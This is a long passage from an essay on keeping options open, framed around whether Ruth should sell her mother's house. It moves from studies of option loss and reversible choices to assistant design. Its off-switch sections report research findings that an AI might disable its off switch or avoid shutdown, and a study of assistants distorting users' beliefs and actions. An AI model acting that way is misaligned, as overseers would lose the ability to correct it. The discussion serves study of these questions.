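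But some of the uncertainty in these decisions is ordinary. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all women describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't use the first figure, and a system with detailed records could improve her estimate by giving her the second. Moss argues that she also has to rule out belonging to some other exceptional group, and that with a transformative experience she may not know which of her traits matter. Better data can reduce that problem, but it can't settle which of her selves should judge the result.

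Ji's evidence for the second half of the argument, that AI leads people to overlook all this, is much weaker. One case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a meeting that never took place. The other is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also automating the junior jobs she hopes to get. The guard believed something false, and the student faces an uncertain job market. Better facts would have helped both, so neither case shows that a forecast led someone to overlook a question that facts couldn't answer.

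Ji reports no experiment on this. Researchers could ask people facing a big decision how sure they are and which questions still trouble them, then show some of them a forecast and ask again. If those who saw it became surer about the likely outcome but were as concerned as before about who they would become, Ji's worry would be overstated.

The remedies Ji proposes are sensible even if the illusion turns out to be rare. A system should make clear what it can't determine and which idea of success it assumes. It should also be adapted to the user's situation, since a person with family and teachers to consult can treat a recommendation as one opinion among many, while someone with nobody to ask may rely on it alone. And when a recommended path fails, the institutions behind it should help people return to the alternatives they gave up. A funded place on another course would let the student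 learn from the choice and still change it, as the buyer's promise does for Ruth.

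## Do people overvalue open options?

The buyer's promise to sell the house back adds 22.5 points, on average, to the value of selling today. That figure assumes that the fee is the option's only drawback for Ruth. It is a good guide to what she will pay only if people pay no more for options than they are worth. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt both assumptions. Students who could exchange a picture they had chosen grew less attached to it than students who couldn't, and players in a computer game gave up money to keep options that were worth almost nothing to them.

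### Three doors and a hundred clicks

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, asked 157 people to play a game with three doors on a screen. Each player had 100 clicks. Clicking on a door opened a room, and each click inside the room paid a small random sum. Switching rooms used up a click and paid nothing. The payments varied more in some rooms than in others. Although the players didn't know it, every room paid 3 cents a click on average, so the best plan was to pick any room and stay there.

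For some players, all the doors stayed open. For the rest, each click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door that a player ignored for 15 clicks vanished permanently. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. They gave up 14% of what they could have earned, or about 40 cents out of $3, while the others gave up 8%.

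Some of this switching was sensible, because the players had to visit the rooms to find out what they paid. Shin and Ariely therefore ran the game again with 105 people and 50 clicks. They gave some players an unpaid practice round and told others that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups changed rooms less than players who started with no information, but the threat of losing a door still increased switching by about as much as before. The threat also made players more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, which uses two extra clicks to see one more random payment. Once a player knows that the rooms pay the same on average, a spare room has almost no quasi-option value, because nothing the player could learn later is likely to make moving there worthwhile.

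In a third version, some players also paid 3 cents each time they changed rooms. They seemed to switch somewhat less, but the threat of vanishing doors again made a clear difference. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of switching. However, they list the average payment in this version as 10 cents a click, in which case the fee raised the cost by less than a third. This evidence that players would ignore a high price is therefore weaker than it seems.

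### Loss or flexibility?

The players might have wanted to be able to use the other rooms later, or they might have disliked seeing a door disappear. To separate the two motives, Shin and Ariely let some players bring back a door that had vanished. When this was free, a player could enter the room by clicking on a small box, just as if the door were still there. Someone who cared only about flexibility would have had no reason to keep visiting the doors. The rooms in this version paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average.

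| What happened to an unused door | Average number of room changes |
|---|---|
| It stayed open | 6.1 |
| It vanished for good | 12.8 |
| It vanished, but the player could reopen it free | 10.4 |
| It vanished, but the player could reopen it for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| It vanished, but the player could reopen it for 30 cents | 12.1 |

In Shin and Ariely's experiment, players who could reopen vanished doors for free still changed rooms far more often than players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss explains this behaviour better than a desire for flexibility.

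That seems right, but there were only 91 players in five groups. In this sample, extra switching was about a third lower when reopening was free. That difference could easily be due to chance, but groups of about 18 people are too small to rule out a role for flexibility.

An aversion to loss could push Ruth toward either keeping the house or selling it. Selling would close off the life she might have there, so she might keep it too long. But the offer is also an option, and it lapses on Friday. She might accept it only because she is about to lose it, or pay the buyer more for an extension than the extra time is worth.

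### When a spare door is worth having

Later experimenters doubted that people are as careless as the original game suggests. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When every room yielded an average of 3 points a click, people typically kept four to six options open until the end. When some rooms yielded 1 point, some 3 and some 5, they kept only one to three and mostly dropped the bad ones, so people can evidently let an option go once they can tell it is inferior.

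Having more doors did not in itself make people more willing to give some up, contrary to what Ejova and colleagues had expected. Players with nine equally good doors that could vanish still changed rooms about four times in their last ten clicks, when they had hardly any time left to use what they might learn.

Keeping an alternative can also be sensible if the present option may get worse. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, tested this with 63 students, who played slot machines in three imaginary casinos. The students heard rumours that payouts fell the longer a player stayed in one casino, rose in another, and did not change in the third. In fact, staying made no difference in any of them.

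In the casino that supposedly stayed the same, students whose rooms could close changed rooms 8.9 times on average, compared with 5.5 times for students whose rooms stayed open. This confirms Shin and Ariely's main result, though 3.4 extra moves out of 100 clicks is a fairly small loss. The threat of closure had a much larger effect in the casino where students expected the machines to run down and a spare machine would be most useful. Neth and colleagues conclude that an apparently irrational habit may be a reasonable adaptation to a world in which good options often go bad.

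This explains why the effect varies, but the threat also led to more switching where students expected the machines to improve. Neth and colleagues reply that outside a laboratory, nobody can be sure that an option will never get worse. They also found that students who kept threatened rooms open in the supposedly declining casino were worse at finding the best machine, apparently because they spent too little time on any one machine. Keeping several options open can thus make it harder to learn which is best, a drawback that the economists' models leave out.

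Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, tested whether people keep options open as insurance against change. They ran two online experiments, with 400 and 300 people. Each person played the same game three times, making 50 choices among six options each time. The average payments stayed fixed for some players and drifted for others. If people were hedging, they should have kept more options when payments drifted. In the first experiment they kept only slightly more, an average of 5.2 options when payments changed quickly and 4.6 when they didn't change at all. The second experiment showed no such pattern.

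Navarro and colleagues also compared the players with a computer model that learned from the payments and favoured whichever options were most likely to be best. The model made much the same choices as people when options couldn't vanish. When options could vanish, the model usually ended with one or two and people with three or four, even where payments were fixed. People kept fewer options as they gained experience, though never as few as the model.

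Navarro and colleagues suggest that people who know they can't plan very far ahead may keep more options than they can see a use for. Doing so could be wise when choosing a career, where the reasons for wanting an alternative are hard to list in advance, but in the game it led to worse choices. In the first experiment, when payments were fixed, players near the end of a game picked one of the two best options 96% of the time if no options could vanish and 82% of the time if options could vanish.

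These games show that people tend to give up too much to keep options that are worth little, especially when the alternatives are hard to tell apart. They aren't evidence that Ruth's figure of 22.5 points is too high, because her option could change what she does and bring a large gain. She should be more suspicious of her reluctance to sell once she has nearly made up her mind. If there is only a 5% chance that she will want to live in the house, waiting is worth 57.25 points and selling now is worth 60, so waiting would cost her £6,600.

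### Two photographs

Being able to change a choice may affect how people feel about what they chose, even when keeping that option open takes no money or effort. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught 64 Harvard students to print black-and-white photographs. Each student took twelve pictures of their time at the university, printed two, and then had to give one up, supposedly for the project's files in England. Some students could swap the print they had kept for the other one within a few days. The rest had to make a final choice, because the experimenter said she was sending the print they gave up off at once.

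Before choosing, the students rated how strongly they preferred one print to the other. Some rated the prints again a few days later, while others predicted at the outset how they would feel by then. Gilbert and Ebert analysed 55 students, 25 of whom reported their actual feelings. Students who couldn't swap came to favour their own print over the other more strongly than students who could. The students who made predictions expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

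Only one student asked for a swap. About six days after the chance to swap had expired, the students who had been given that chance still seemed to be behind the other students, though the evidence for this was weaker.

One weakness of this study is that the students knew before choosing whether their choice would be final, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran another experiment with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and then chose between copies of their third- and fourth-ranked posters. The experimenter told them only after they had chosen whether they could exchange their poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, while students who could exchange it ranked it about the same. As in the first study, a separate group failed to predict the difference.

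Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the one that allowed an exchange, which had left students less pleased with their poster, and 84% thought the average student would prefer it too.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people try to change what they dislike and find ways to accept what they can't change. A buyer who can't return a cramped sports car learns to enjoy how snug it is, while a buyer who can still return it keeps noticing the lack of room. People don't foresee that they will come to accept a choice they can't undo, so they see only the advantages of being able to change their minds.

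### How firm is the finding?

Both original results come from small samples, with 25 students reporting their feelings about photographs and 29 about posters, and both only narrowly pass the usual statistical test. The poster experiment does avoid one common problem. People's first ranking of two similar posters is partly random, so the poster they choose may rise in a second ranking even if their tastes haven't changed. But this should affect people who could exchange their poster and people who couldn't equally, because nobody knew whether an exchange was possible until after choosing.

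Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster (2011) later found similar effects. In *Keeping one's options open*, they report that matters connected with a decision came to mind more readily while people could still change it. In a second experiment, people who had made a reversible choice felt more regret and had less working memory (the capacity to hold and use information briefly) available. By contrast, Gilbert and Ebert's photography students said they had thought about their prints equally often whether or not they could swap them, perhaps because people don't notice how much an open decision occupies them.

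In *Reversible decisions*, Bullens and colleagues (2013) found that after a final decision, people thought of the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one. After a reversible decision, their attention turned to what was wrong with the chosen option. This supports Gilbert and Ebert's account of the sports car.

The largest reported effect comes from *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which asked 130 students in Shanghai to hire one of three job candidates with similar ratings. Satisfaction fell sharply among the 64 students who could still change their decision, although only three did so. But before rating their satisfaction again, all the students answered questions about how much better things might have been with another candidate. Those questions may have troubled students more if they could still act on the answers.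 The effect is so large that it would be unwise to expect a similar one outside this experiment.

Not everyone is happier with a final choice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, Rebecca Shiner used a questionnaire to find out how students make decisions, then repeated the poster experiment with them in work published in 2015. Students who usually settle for something good enough were happier with a final choice, but those who search hard for the best option, whom psychologists call maximizers, were happier when they could change their minds. Most students in a follow-up preferred the reversible version, though some of the most extreme maximizers wanted a final decision to cope with their anxiety.

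In *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), Bullens and van Harreveld say that earlier research has "unequivocally shown" that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied. That claim is too strong, given Shiner's results for maximizers. Bullens's earlier thesis, *Having second thoughts*, noted that very few studies had compared reversible and irreversible decisions. Nobody seems to have published a large, preregistered replication of the photograph or poster experiment.

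The theory behind the finding is also less secure than it once was. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, which would explain why they come to like a final choice. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) describe their attempt to repeat one of the theory's major experiments as mostly a failure, though they don't think this disproves the theory. Gilbert and Ebert point out that dissonance theory could explain the opposite of what they found, since a person who declines to swap has in effect chosen the same thing twice.

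Many people therefore probably become less attached to a choice they can still undo. It is much less certain how large this effect is and how far it extends to homes, jobs and marriages. Gilbert and Ebert mention that Americans had become less satisfied with their marriages for 25 years, even though easier divorce should have raised average satisfaction among couples who stay together by letting the unhappiest leave. The psychologist David Myers suggested that satisfaction might have fallen because marriage had become a choice people could change. But the trend is weak evidence for this, because so much else about marriage changed in those years.

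### Liking a thing more and being better off

Even if the finding is sound, people who like a final choice more may not be better off. Gilbert and Ebert's students compared one print with another or ranked nine posters, whereas Levitt's participants rated their own happiness after their coin tosses. A student could come to prefer the photograph she kept more strongly by deciding that the lost one was badly lit, without enjoying the kept one any more than before.

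The extra liking may also be rationalisation. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps and often endorsed the face they had just rejected. If people can come to approve of something they didn't choose, their approval is poor evidence that it suits them best.

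Whether this matters depends on what makes a life go well. If what counts is how a person feels, a comforting story about a lost photograph benefits the student, who has to live with the print on the wall either way. If what counts is having what one would want after seeing the alternatives clearly, the story adds nothing and may hide a mistake. Suppose Ruth sells the house, though she would have loved living there, and persuades herself that it was damp. She may feel content, but she has lost a home that was worth 100 points to her. Her contentment makes the mistake less harmful, but it doesn't show that she was right to sell.

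The experiments also measured the downside of an open choice in a case where its benefit was close to zero. Students had ranked the two posters next to each other and had already seen both, so they had little to gain from an exchange and were unlikely to learn much in a month. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the benefit of being able to change one's mind may well outweigh the downside when people know little about an option in advance and could make a terrible mistake, as with a job or a spouse.

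### What an open year may cost Ruth

Living with an undecided question can still be unpleasant, and Ruth should count that against waiting. If she is certain to learn what she wants within a year, waiting is worth 77.5 points and selling now is worth 60. She should therefore sell now if a year of uncertainty would be worse for her than losing 17.5 points, or £42,000. This limit is much lower if she is less likely to learn what she wants. With a probability p of learning it, the limit is 22.5p − 5 points.

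| Chance that she learns what she wants | Most the open year can cost her | The same sum per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £42,000 | £3,500 |
| 75% | £28,500 | £2,375 |
| 50% | £15,000 | £1,250 |
| 25% | £1,500 | £125 |

She can ask herself whether she would pay that much each month to have the matter settled. Few people would pay £3,500, but someone who lies awake over the decision might well pay £125. She shouldn't just ask herself whether she would like more time, because most people would say yes without imagining life with the question still open.

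Waiting also mostly delays the comfort of a final decision. If Ruth sells next year, she can start making her peace with the sale then, so she should count about one year of lost comfort against waiting rather than a lifetime of it.

If an open decision troubles her, that may be a reason to wait less time. In the earlier example of a trial stay in the house, each month had an even chance of settling the question and took 1 point off her total, and her best plan was to stay for four months. Suppose the uncertainty takes off another 2 points, or £4,800, for every month of the trial. Two months is then best, at about 68.5 points. Four months is worth 65.9, and a whole year only 41.5, which is far worse than selling at once. She should still try living there, but set an early date for deciding.

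The poster experiment is a closer parallel to the buyer's promise to sell the house back, because students who could exchange a poster had already chosen one, just as Ruth would already have sold. Knowing she could return, she might be slower to settle anywhere else. If that took 8 points off the value of her year, the promise would be worth at most 14.5 points to her instead of 22.5. Buying the house back might also bring some regret, which people who change their minds seem to feel even when things turn out well. The psychologist Geir Kirkebøen, speaking to Science Norway, suggests this is partly because people dwell more on what they have given up than on what they have gained.

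## Does it matter whether the assistant or the user is the one who is unsure?

So far, the person who was unsure has also been the one who waited, learned and chose. When an assistant handles the sale, it may not know what Ruth wants because she hasn't told it, or because she doesn't know yet herself. It might put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, but it should act differently in each.

### Four cases

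Suppose that asking Ruth costs 1 point, or £2,400, for the interruption and the time she spends answering. That is a lot for one message, but it will do for the example. If she already knows what she wants, the assistant can ask her and then either keep the house or accept the offer, which is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 60 − 1 = 79.

If it turns the offer down and waits a year for her wishes to become clear, she gets 77.5. Asking is better because it saves her the 5 points she would lose by selling late. The table gives the average value of each plan in all four cases. As in the original example, the buyer stays and Ruth will certainly know what she wants within a year.

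| Who knows what Ruth wants | Acting at once | Asking her, then acting at once | Keeping the house for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 79 | 77.5 |
| Only Ruth | 60 | 79 | 77.5 |
| Neither | 60 | 59 | 77.5 |
| Only the assistant | 80 | 79 | 77.5 |

If neither knows, the assistant loses a point by asking, learns nothing, and still has to choose between a sale worth 60 and a year's delay worth 77.5. So the assistant's ignorance is mainly a reason to ask, while the user's ignorance can be a reason to keep an option open. An assistant that confuses the two might delay the sale for a year to keep open a choice Ruth made months ago, or press her for an answer she doesn't have.

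It is hard to see how an assistant could know what Ruth wants before she does, as the last row assumes. In practice it would have a forecast, perhaps based on her messages or on what similar people chose. The earlier rule still applies, so the assistant has a case for selling only if the chance that she will want to live there is below about 11%. Selling gains her only 5 points even if the forecast is right, and loses her 40 if she would have wanted to live in the house. Because the gain is so small, the assistant should tell her the forecast and let her object.

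Often the assistant won't know whether Ruth has made up her mind. If it asks, and waits when she can't answer, the plan is worth 80 points when she knows and 77.5 when she doesn't, minus 1 for the question. That beats waiting without asking if the chance that she knows is above 40%. A deadline strengthens the case for asking instead of just waiting. If the buyer is certain to leave on Friday and nobody else will pay more than 10 points, the assistant should sell if she can't answer, and the question is worth asking if there is more than a 5% chance that she knows.

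### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied the case in which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, wanted to know when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can take some action straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Call the value of the action to her U, and let being switched off be worth 0. If she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, the robot's incentive to let her decide is

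E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This has the same form as quasi-option value, and it can't be negative for the same reason. In Arrow and Fisher's model the information comes from the passage of time, and here it comes from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

For Ruth's house, let the action be selling now, and let switching off mean keeping the house for good. Selling gains her 60 points if she doesn't want to live there and loses her 40 if she does. Each is 50% likely, so selling gains her 10 on average. If she decides, she sells only when it is a gain, which averages 30. The assistant's incentive to let her decide is therefore 20 points. This equals the expected loss from selling without asking her, a 50% chance of losing 40.

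The result assumes a good deal about the person's judgement. She must know whether the action is good for her and choose accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also analyse a person who makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to let her decide becomes

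σ² × (how strongly her permission depends on U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules its best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If the robot is nearly certain what is best, and the person's choices hardly depend on what is good for her, the robot will go ahead without asking.

Suppose Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. The game leaves no time to correct a mistake, so letting her decide is worth 80 − 50e, which is better than selling without asking only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If she doesn't know what she wants and tosses a coin, letting her decide is worth 55, and by this reasoning the assistant should sell the house without consulting her. That seems wrong, partly because the game doesn't account for the house being hers,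 and also because it leaves out the best plan when neither of them knows, which is to wait until she does. The off-switch game is therefore a good argument for asking, but it gives little guidance on preserving options for someone who is still unsure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot more uncertain made it more willing to let the person decide. But making it less certain than the evidence warranted also made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their model can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

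Later work has found more gaps. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does can't be certain of learning what people actually prefer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In that version, even a machine that helps a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Ruth's assistant reads her mail, so it might have seen a surveyor's warning about the foundations that she hasn't opened. If she refused the offer without having read the warning, her refusal would be weak evidence of what she would want if she had. The assistant could address this by showing her the letter. In the paper's model, more communication never lowers the value the two can expect to achieve together, but when they can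 exchange only a limited amount, adding communication can make the machine defer less.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who doesn't yet know what she likes. In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. Shin and Ariely's three doors were a game of this kind. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm each round, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. She sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests. The researchers measured success by regret, the total payout lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

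If the person knew the best arm and only occasionally chose the wrong one, the robot could easily help by pulling whichever arm she asked for most often. It would make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they played. If she is still learning, regret keeps growing even with ideal help, because the robot can't know more about the arms than a player working alone would.

The copying rule can do lasting harm to a learner. Suppose Ruth has a usual café where lunch is good half the time, and she tries a new one where it is good nine times in ten, but her first lunch there is bad. If she always goes where her record is best, she will never return, and an assistant that books whatever she has requested most often will keep sending her to the worse café. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen. They also describe a robot that avoids the problem, as long as she requests whichever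 option has the best record more often than she requests any other. The robot makes her try every option again from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise chooses the one she has requested most.

They tested the idea on simulated people, in games with four arms and 50 rounds, where each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. For each way of learning, they trained a neural network to assist. The table shows how much the assistance changed the total reward when the robot had the right model of the person, and when it wrongly assumed she already knew the best arm.

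| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with a random choice one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
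| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that mistook a learner for someone with settled tastes left her worse off than having no robot. A robot with the right model helped everyone except the near-perfect player, who had little to gain and did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute that small loss to their approximate training method.

The person who was easiest to help played poorly on her own. She stayed with an arm after a win and switched after a loss, so she never settled on the best one, but each of her requests revealed whether the last pull had won. With help, her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. More generally, the more a person's requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the pair's regret. So it may be more useful for Ruth to tell her assistant that she slept badly in the house than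 to give it a considered verdict.

When the robot had to choose in each round between pulling an arm itself and letting the person pull one, it developed a three-stage pattern. It first pulled arms so that she could learn about them, then watched which ones she chose, and then pulled arms based on what it had seen. The first stage appeared only when the robot's model allowed for her learning. An assistant that follows this pattern would propose a few nights in the house before Friday, and wouldn't treat her reaction to one cold, miserable visit as her final view.

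Nobody has shown that these results carry over to real people, whose ways of learning are harder to model. A wrong model can also do harm. The first person in the table did 2.18 worse with the robot trained for people who pick each arm as often as it seems likely to be best. The game also leaves out irreversibility, which matters most for Ruth's sale. A player can return to any arm, so the robot can safely override a request and try something else, but an assistant that sold Ruth's house to see how she felt about it couldn't undo the sale. The lesson for Ruth is limited to trials she can undo, which the assistant should suggest rather than impose.

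### When more time won't settle it

Ruth's "I don't know" could also mean that her preferences are incomplete, so that she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. Suppose she knows just what each life would be like. Living in the house would keep faith with her mother and selling it would make her more comfortable, but she has no rate at which to trade one against the other.

Waiting can't help her as it did before, because no fact is missing. If she sells next year, she gets 5 points less for the house and has learned nothing that makes up for it, so the delay has no quasi-option value. An assistant can't tell this case from ordinary doubt just from her saying she is unsure, but it could ask what she might find out that would settle the matter. If she mentions her firm's policy on remote work, or how she would sleep there, she has something to wait for. If she can't think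 of anything, Chang's suggestion that a person can commit herself to one option may fit her better than waiting another year.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone like this who has to give an answer anyway. She has two measures of value and combines them with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. She may choose the house on Monday and the sale on Tuesday, although nothing she cares about has changed. A robot that assumes a single scale of value will see this as a mistake. If the robot is also certain of what she values, it will never let her decide, for the same reason that the car shouldn't offer the toddler a switch.

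They propose letting people say that they can't compare two options. They then prove that if the person is rational, letting her decide is never dominated, meaning no other course is better for her by every measure she has. They use this to criticize a common way of training language models, in which people must choose the better of two answers, and call current alignment procedures "flawed from the start".

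That verdict seems too harsh, because the damaging result applies only to a robot with no doubt about what the person values. A robot that tracks its own uncertainty may still defer to someone who looks erratic. This is supported by Benavoli and colleagues' own 1,000 simulated cases, in which robots with a single best guess about the person's values never deferred, while robots that also estimated their own uncertainty sometimes did. Their remedy is also incomplete. When no option dominates, their robot stays undecided and takes no action, but for Ruth's assistant, taking no action until Friday means refusing the offer.

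The practical point about forced answers still holds, and it also applies to a user who is simply unsure. Suppose the assistant insists that Ruth choose between keeping and selling, and she picks at random because she doesn't know yet. Half the time she says "keep", finds out what she wants during the year and gets 77.5 on average. The other half she says "sell" and gets 60. Subtracting 1 point for the question leaves an average of 67.75, which is 9.75 points, or £23,400, less than she would get by waiting. If the assistant accepted "I don't know yet" as an answer, she would lose only the 1 point for the question.

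### Does the user go on learning?

Keeping the house is worthwhile only if Ruth continues to learn what she wants, and her assistant could affect whether she does. If it tells her each month how she ought to feel about the house, and she agrees, she may end the year knowing no more about what she wants.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how often assistants take over people's judgement. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote it. After a quick screening removed irrelevant chats, such as technical work, another Claude model rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three measures.

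The study illustrates its measures with a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts his picture of reality. It might press him to rank jobs above wildlife against his own values, which distorts his value judgement. Or it might write his public comment for him and misstate his position, which distorts his action. The raters looked for conversations that could lead to these distortions, since a transcript seldom shows what a person really values.

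| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of reality | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Milder cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion, according to Anthropic's summary. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Ruth's question about her mother's house is much closer to the first group.

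People mostly handed over their judgement willingly. They asked "what should I do" or "am I wrong", took the answer and seldom pushed back. Some sent messages the assistant had drafted to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues are concerned about people whose beliefs, values or actions end up not being their own. They don't regard all deference as harmful, or every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who forgets how to steer by the stars because she has satellite navigation can still go where she wants.

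In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had made a judgement or acted against their own values, but stayed high when someone had apparently come to believe something false. A company that trained its assistant only to earn good ratings could therefore encourage this behaviour. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the increase may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

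The rates are rough. The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who later regretted a decision but never mentioned it. More than 95% of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but with only four levels, an error of one can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The study also didn't measure learning, and whether someone asks an assistant what to do is not a reliable sign of whether she is working out what she wants. The figures show that people sometimes hand over the kind of judgement Ruth needs to exercise, but not how much less they learn about themselves as a result.

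For Ruth, the effect could be large. Suppose she is certain to know her mind after a year if she thinks for herself, but has only a 20% chance if she leaves the thinking to her assistant. Waiting is worth 77.5 in the first case and 59.5 in the second, where she would do slightly better to sell today. A less visible risk is that she ends the year feeling sure when she is only repeating the assistant's guess. If the assistant could have made the same guess today, she learned nothing new by keeping the house for a year.

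## When should an AI agent stop before an action that cannot be undone?

Ruth will sell her mother's house at most once, but an assistant that runs her affairs deletes files, sends messages and pays bills every day, and many of these actions are hard to undo. If the assistant asked about all of them, Ruth might as well do the work herself, but if it never asked, it would eventually destroy something she wanted.

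For actions like these, the economists' argument implies that the assistant should pause when the expected loss that a check would prevent is greater than the loss from the delay and interruption. This is Bernanke's rule for firms, applied to delays of minutes rather than years.

### A folder and a water bill

Suppose an AI assistant is clearing Ruth's storage account and finds a folder of scans that looks like a duplicate. There is a 2% chance that it holds the only scans of her mother's letters, which are worth £500 to her. The expected loss from permanently deleting the folder is 2% × £500 = £10. Answering a question would take time and concentration worth only £2 to Ruth, so the assistant should ask first.

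Then her usual £40 water bill arrives. There is a 1% chance that paying it would be a mistake, perhaps because she has already paid, and that she would never get the money back. The expected loss is 40p, so the assistant should pay without asking, even though the payment is as final as the deletion.

Now suppose the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, and restoring the folder would cost £1 of Ruth's time. This helps only if she notices the loss within that time.

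| What the assistant does | Chance that she would notice in time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first | Not needed | £2.00 |
| Deletes the folder and tells her | 90% | £1.52 |
| Deletes the folder and says nothing | 50% | £5.01 |

The middle figure includes 50p for reading the message. If the folder can be restored, the assistant can reasonably delete it without asking, but only if it tells her it has done so. It can often avoid the problem more cheaply by looking in the folder first.

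Stopping can also do harm. If Ruth is on a plane until after Friday's deadline, the assistant should ask the buyer for more time. It can't unsend that message, but Ruth will lose the buyer if it doesn't send one.

### Is expected value the wrong tool?

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that a system that maximises expected value will commit itself too early. Citing Arrow and Fisher, and Dixit and Pindyck, Li says such a system treats a decision as "a one-shot calculation" and so gives too little weight to what it might learn later.

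That is a fair criticism of a calculation that compares only acting now with never acting. But Arrow and Fisher, like Dixit and Pindyck, corrected that calculation by including later learning in the expected value, as Ruth's 77.5 points for waiting do. Li also describes cases where the harm from an error has no limit. Comparing expected values doesn't work in those cases, but deleting a folder isn't one of them. Li's other reasons for keeping people in charge, such as legal responsibility, don't depend on this argument.

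Agents may also be too hasty because of how they are tested. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that most tests of agents reward finishing the task and give no credit for a sensible pause. It cites earlier work showing that some graders give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Suppose an agent that maximises expected value has a 60% chance of guessing correctly what the user meant. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing is worth 0.6 and stopping is worth nothing, so the agent guesses. If the score included the harm of a wrong guess, say as −10, guessing would be worth −3.4 and the agent would stop.

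### Sorting actions by how well one can undo them

An assistant needs to know which of its actions it can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, which the table illustrates with examples from Ruth's affairs.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a bill | Act |
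| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private note after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Booking a van with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask each time |
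| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the step or make up for it | Emailing the buyer | Never act without approval |

An action's worst effect determines its class, and an action that nobody has classified counts as irreversible.

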